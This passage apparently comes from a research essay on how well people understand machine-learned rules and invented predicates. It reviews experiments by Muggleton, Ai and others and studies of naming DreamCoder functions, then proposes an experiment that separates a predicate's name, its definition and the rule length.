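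The first group took the test twice, so practice may have contributed to their improvement. But the second group took it only once and still scored 2.57 points more than the first group had without the rules. That difference is nearly four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The size of the improvement is harder to interpret. Students without the rules averaged 1.76, well below the three points that random guessing would give, so many of them probably answered "don't know", which counts as zero. Some of the increase may therefore come from students being more willing to answer when they had the rules, but guessing alone would not explain an average of 5.24.

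Muggleton and colleagues describe this as the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning, but it is not evidence about invented predicates. *Inductive Programming Lecture 6 Comprehensibility* (Muggleton, 2024) lists the four rules. The first is `exothermic(X,Y) :- q1(X,Z), q1(Z,Y)`, and the other three cover the remaining combinations of `q1` and `q2`.

These are the four grandparent rules in unfamiliar words, written entirely in the given vocabulary with no invented predicate. The students learned to apply them. The three-rule version with an invented predicate is shorter, but nobody gave it to a comparable group, so the experiment can't show whether students would have learned more from it.

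### Explanations that lower performance

A correct explanation can also make people worse at a task. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues studied this with noughts and crosses in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020). Three trials with the ordinary game showed no consistent effect, possibly because many of the adults could already play well. The researchers then disguised the game as one about islands with nine territories, in which a player wins by taking all three territories on an island or three with the same resource. The winning combinations correspond exactly to those of the original game.

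A learning program called MIPlain had produced rules for winning in one, two or three of the player's own moves. The rules for two moves use the idea of a pair, which is two marks in a line whose third square is empty (the variables have more telling names here):

```
win_2(Before,After) :- move(Before,After), win_2_1(After).
win_2_1(Board) :- number_of_pairs(Board,x,2),
                  number_of_pairs(Board,o,0).
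```

A player should make a move that gives them two pairs and leaves the opponent with none, because the opponent can block only one pair.

The main comparison involved 58 people recruited online, all with middling scores on a first test. Half practised with only the correct answers, and the other half also received explanations in words and pictures. On positions that take two moves to win, the explanations led to better scores (p = 0.028). On positions that take three moves, people with explanations got worse (p = 0.005). The explanations made no clear difference when one move was enough.

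The learned program contains invented predicates, such as `win_2_1` above and four others for three-move wins. The participants never saw them, because the researchers unfolded the rules and removed repetitions before putting them into words, so unfamiliar predicate names can't have caused the harm. "Pair" is the closest thing to an invented term in the explanations, but it is a concept the researchers had supplied to MIPlain and explained to both groups.

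Ai and colleagues explain the results with what they call a cognitive window. For an explanation to help, the rules must be simple enough to learn, and applying them must take less mental effort than working out the answer from the basic rules of the game. They measure the difficulty of learning by the number of programs that a learner might have to consider:

```
number of programs = mⁿ × p⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ
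```

Here n is the number of rules, m the number of rule templates, p the number of predicates and j the largest number of conditions in a rule. For the game, m is 4, p is 2 and j is 2, so each additional rule multiplies the number of programs by 32. The researchers asked participants to describe their strategies and concluded that people recruited online could manage two rules and students four. Those limits correspond to 1,024 programs and about a million. The unfolded strategy for three-move wins has seven rules, which corresponds to about 34 billion programs.

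This fits the results, but the researchers estimated the limits from those same results. A new group of readers would be a better test. The measure of mental effort also can't detect the effect of a good name, because it counts a predicate as one unit whatever it is called, so `parent(X,Y)` and `inv1(X,Y)` both score three in total.

Teaching the parts of a complex rule first may make the rule easier to understand. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, tried this with people who had no background in programming. The participants learned to merge two ordered sequences into one and to sort a set of objects by weight. Those who learned merging first understood sorting better than those who learned sorting first. Merging here is like an intermediate predicate that readers practise before they meet a rule that depends on it. The experiment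 varied the order of the lessons and whether people got explanations, but not the name of `merger_1`, the invented helper in the learned definition of merging.

Earlier studies of this kind turned rules into English with hand-written templates. The 2025 successor, subtitled *LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Yet Suffice for Teaching Humans Active Learning Strategy*, reports on a version in which language models wrote the explanations and other models selected the best ones. As the subtitle indicates, these explanations were not yet enough to teach people the strategy. A favourable rating from a model therefore cannot replace a test with readers.

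### Named parts and misleading names

The closest test of folded against unfolded rules used another kind of rule set. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) compares rules that repeat a group of conditions in full with rules that define the group once under a name and then use the name. The researchers call such a group a cognitive chunk. According to *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), a later version of the study, they expected named chunks to save readers time.

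Named chunks slowed readers down on both recipe tasks and clinical tasks (p < 0.001 for each). Readers were also less satisfied with the named chunks. Accuracy changed much less and may have risen slightly with more new concepts. The researchers wonder whether new concepts make people concentrate harder.

Looking up a definition is extra work for someone who has to answer one question about one rule. But someone who uses the same term in fifty rules has to learn it only once, so the results don't rule out a benefit from repeated use. They do show that a reader may find an invented predicate tiresome even when it causes no mistakes.

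*Generative Explanations for Program Synthesizers* (Nazari, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to answering a separate question, whether the name itself helps. It uses DreamCoder, a system that writes programs from examples and invents reusable functions with names like `g1` and `g2`. These are program functions rather than logical predicates, but readers face the same problem. For instance, a program that sorts a list uses `g1` to find the n-th smallest number and `g2` to find the largest.

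When asked to name `g1`, the language model GPT-3.5 suggested `findNearestNumber`. Nazari and colleagues therefore built NomNom, which also shows the model examples of what each function returns. A second model then writes a new function from the proposed name alone. NomNom accepts the name if the program still works on its examples when the new function replaces the old one. The accuracy of the suggested names rose from 24% to 79%. However, the examples can miss errors. For `findLargestElement`, the second model wrote a function that passed even though it returns zero for a list of negative numbers.

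Eighteen students then explained how four programs worked. Each saw two programs with GPT-3.5's original names and two with NomNom's. On the researchers' measure of comprehension, students scored 18% with the original names and 76% with NomNom's.

The good names may have helped, the original names may have done harm, or both may have contributed to this large difference. Of the 12 original names, four were nonsensical and eight were misleading. The two effects can't be separated because no student saw the functions as `g1` and `g2`. Some students noticed that a name didn't seem to fit but trusted it anyway. Others ignored the name and tried to work out the function from the code, nearly always without success.

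The marking may also favour code with good names. Students got credit for stating what a function was for, and a student who sees `findLargestElement` can do that without reading the code. They also had to trace how the functions worked together, which is harder to do from names alone, but some guessed this from the names too.

Students who couldn't explain a function often couldn't explain the functions that depended on it either. One would expect the same with invented predicates when `inv2` depends on `inv1`. In a separate study, 18 other students rated names while looking at examples of what each function returned. Most of them checked the name against the examples, and they found this easier than explaining the programs. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave GPT-3.5's names an average of 0.11 and NomNom's 0.89.

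Readers may also be unaware that they have misunderstood. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, a 2026 study whose title gives its main conclusion, reports an experiment with 86 participants on logical statements about what a function does. The researchers varied whether each statement was correct, whether it came with a comment in plain English, and how good the comment was. Like a name, a comment offers readers an interpretation that the logic may not support, so the same approach would work for invented predicates.

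### A test that separates name, definition and length

None of these studies gave readers the same rules with a correct name, a wrong name and a placeholder for the invented predicate. A new experiment could do this and also compare each version with unfolded rules. Unfolded rules have no invented predicate to name, but a comment can supply the same word. For "grandparent", the six versions would be:

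| Rules | Correct word | Wrong word | No meaningful word |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the invented predicate | calls it `parent` | calls it `ancestor` | calls it `inv1` |
| Unfolded | comment: "each step goes from parent to child" | comment: "each step goes from ancestor to descendant" | no comment |

The wrong word should be close to the right one. Most readers would ignore `teapot`, but people and language models have mistakenly used `ancestor`. Comparing `parent` and `ancestor` with `inv1` measures how much a good name helps and how much a bad one harms. Comparing the two rows shows whether readers do better with a separate term or with the conditions written out.

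Length needs its own comparison, because unfolding usually changes it. The invented predicate makes the program for "great-grandparent" much shorter and the corrected one for "grandfather" slightly longer. A third target can keep the length constant. Suppose `parent` is already in the given vocabulary and the target spans six generations:

```
p(A,G) :- parent(A,B), parent(B,C), parent(C,D),
          parent(D,E), parent(E,F), parent(F,G).
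```

With an invented predicate for "grandparent", three steps are enough:

```
p(A,G) :- inv1(A,C), inv1(C,E), inv1(E,G).
inv1(X,Z) :- parent(X,Y), parent(Y,Z).
```

Both versions have 21 symbols. If readers do worse with `inv1` here but better with it on "great-grandparent", then the extra term makes rules harder to understand, but shortening the rules enough can more than make up for it.

The researchers could measure the effect of the definition by hiding it from some readers. If people who see `ancestor` give the same answers with and without the definition, they are relying on the word. Readers who see `inv1` without a definition can only guess, so their answers provide a baseline.

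The questions have to reveal such misreadings. Half the answers should be "true", and the false cases should include parents, great-grandparents, aunts and pairs in reverse order. Some questions should be about the invented predicate. Readers should have to choose an answer, so that "don't know" doesn't lower the score, and then state how confident they are, so that the researchers can detect confident mistakes. The researchers could ask half the questions with the program on the screen and half without it, because looking up a rule and remembering it are different skills.

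All the concepts in Schmid and colleagues' experiment were familiar, and they left new ones for later work. An unfamiliar concept should have a definition of the same shape as "parent", so that only the familiarity differs. For example:

```
inv1(A,B) :- mother(A,B).
inv1(A,B) :- employer(A,B).
```

English has no word for "mother or employer", so the experimenters could make one up and teach it to half the readers, with a definition and some practice cases, before anyone sees the program. The other readers would spend the same time on an unrelated task, so the new word would be only a placeholder to them. The wrong word could be `parent`, which includes fathers and excludes employers. Testing a descriptive name, `mother_or_employer`, would show whether readers need a new word.

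Each reader should see a given target only once, and the versions and their order should vary from person to person. Sessions need to be short, because participants in the study of programmers began to lose attention after ten items.

The experiment would also need more people than the earlier ones. Scores in the weaker groups of the Osnabrück experiments had a standard deviation of roughly two points out of seven. With that spread, researchers would need about 63 people in each of two separate groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference at the usual 5% level. With ten in each, as in the comparison for "great-grandparent", the difference would have to be about 2.5 points. Testing whether a name helps more with unfamiliar concepts than with familiar ones would take about 126 people in each of the four groups, because researchers would be comparing two differences, each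 with its own error.
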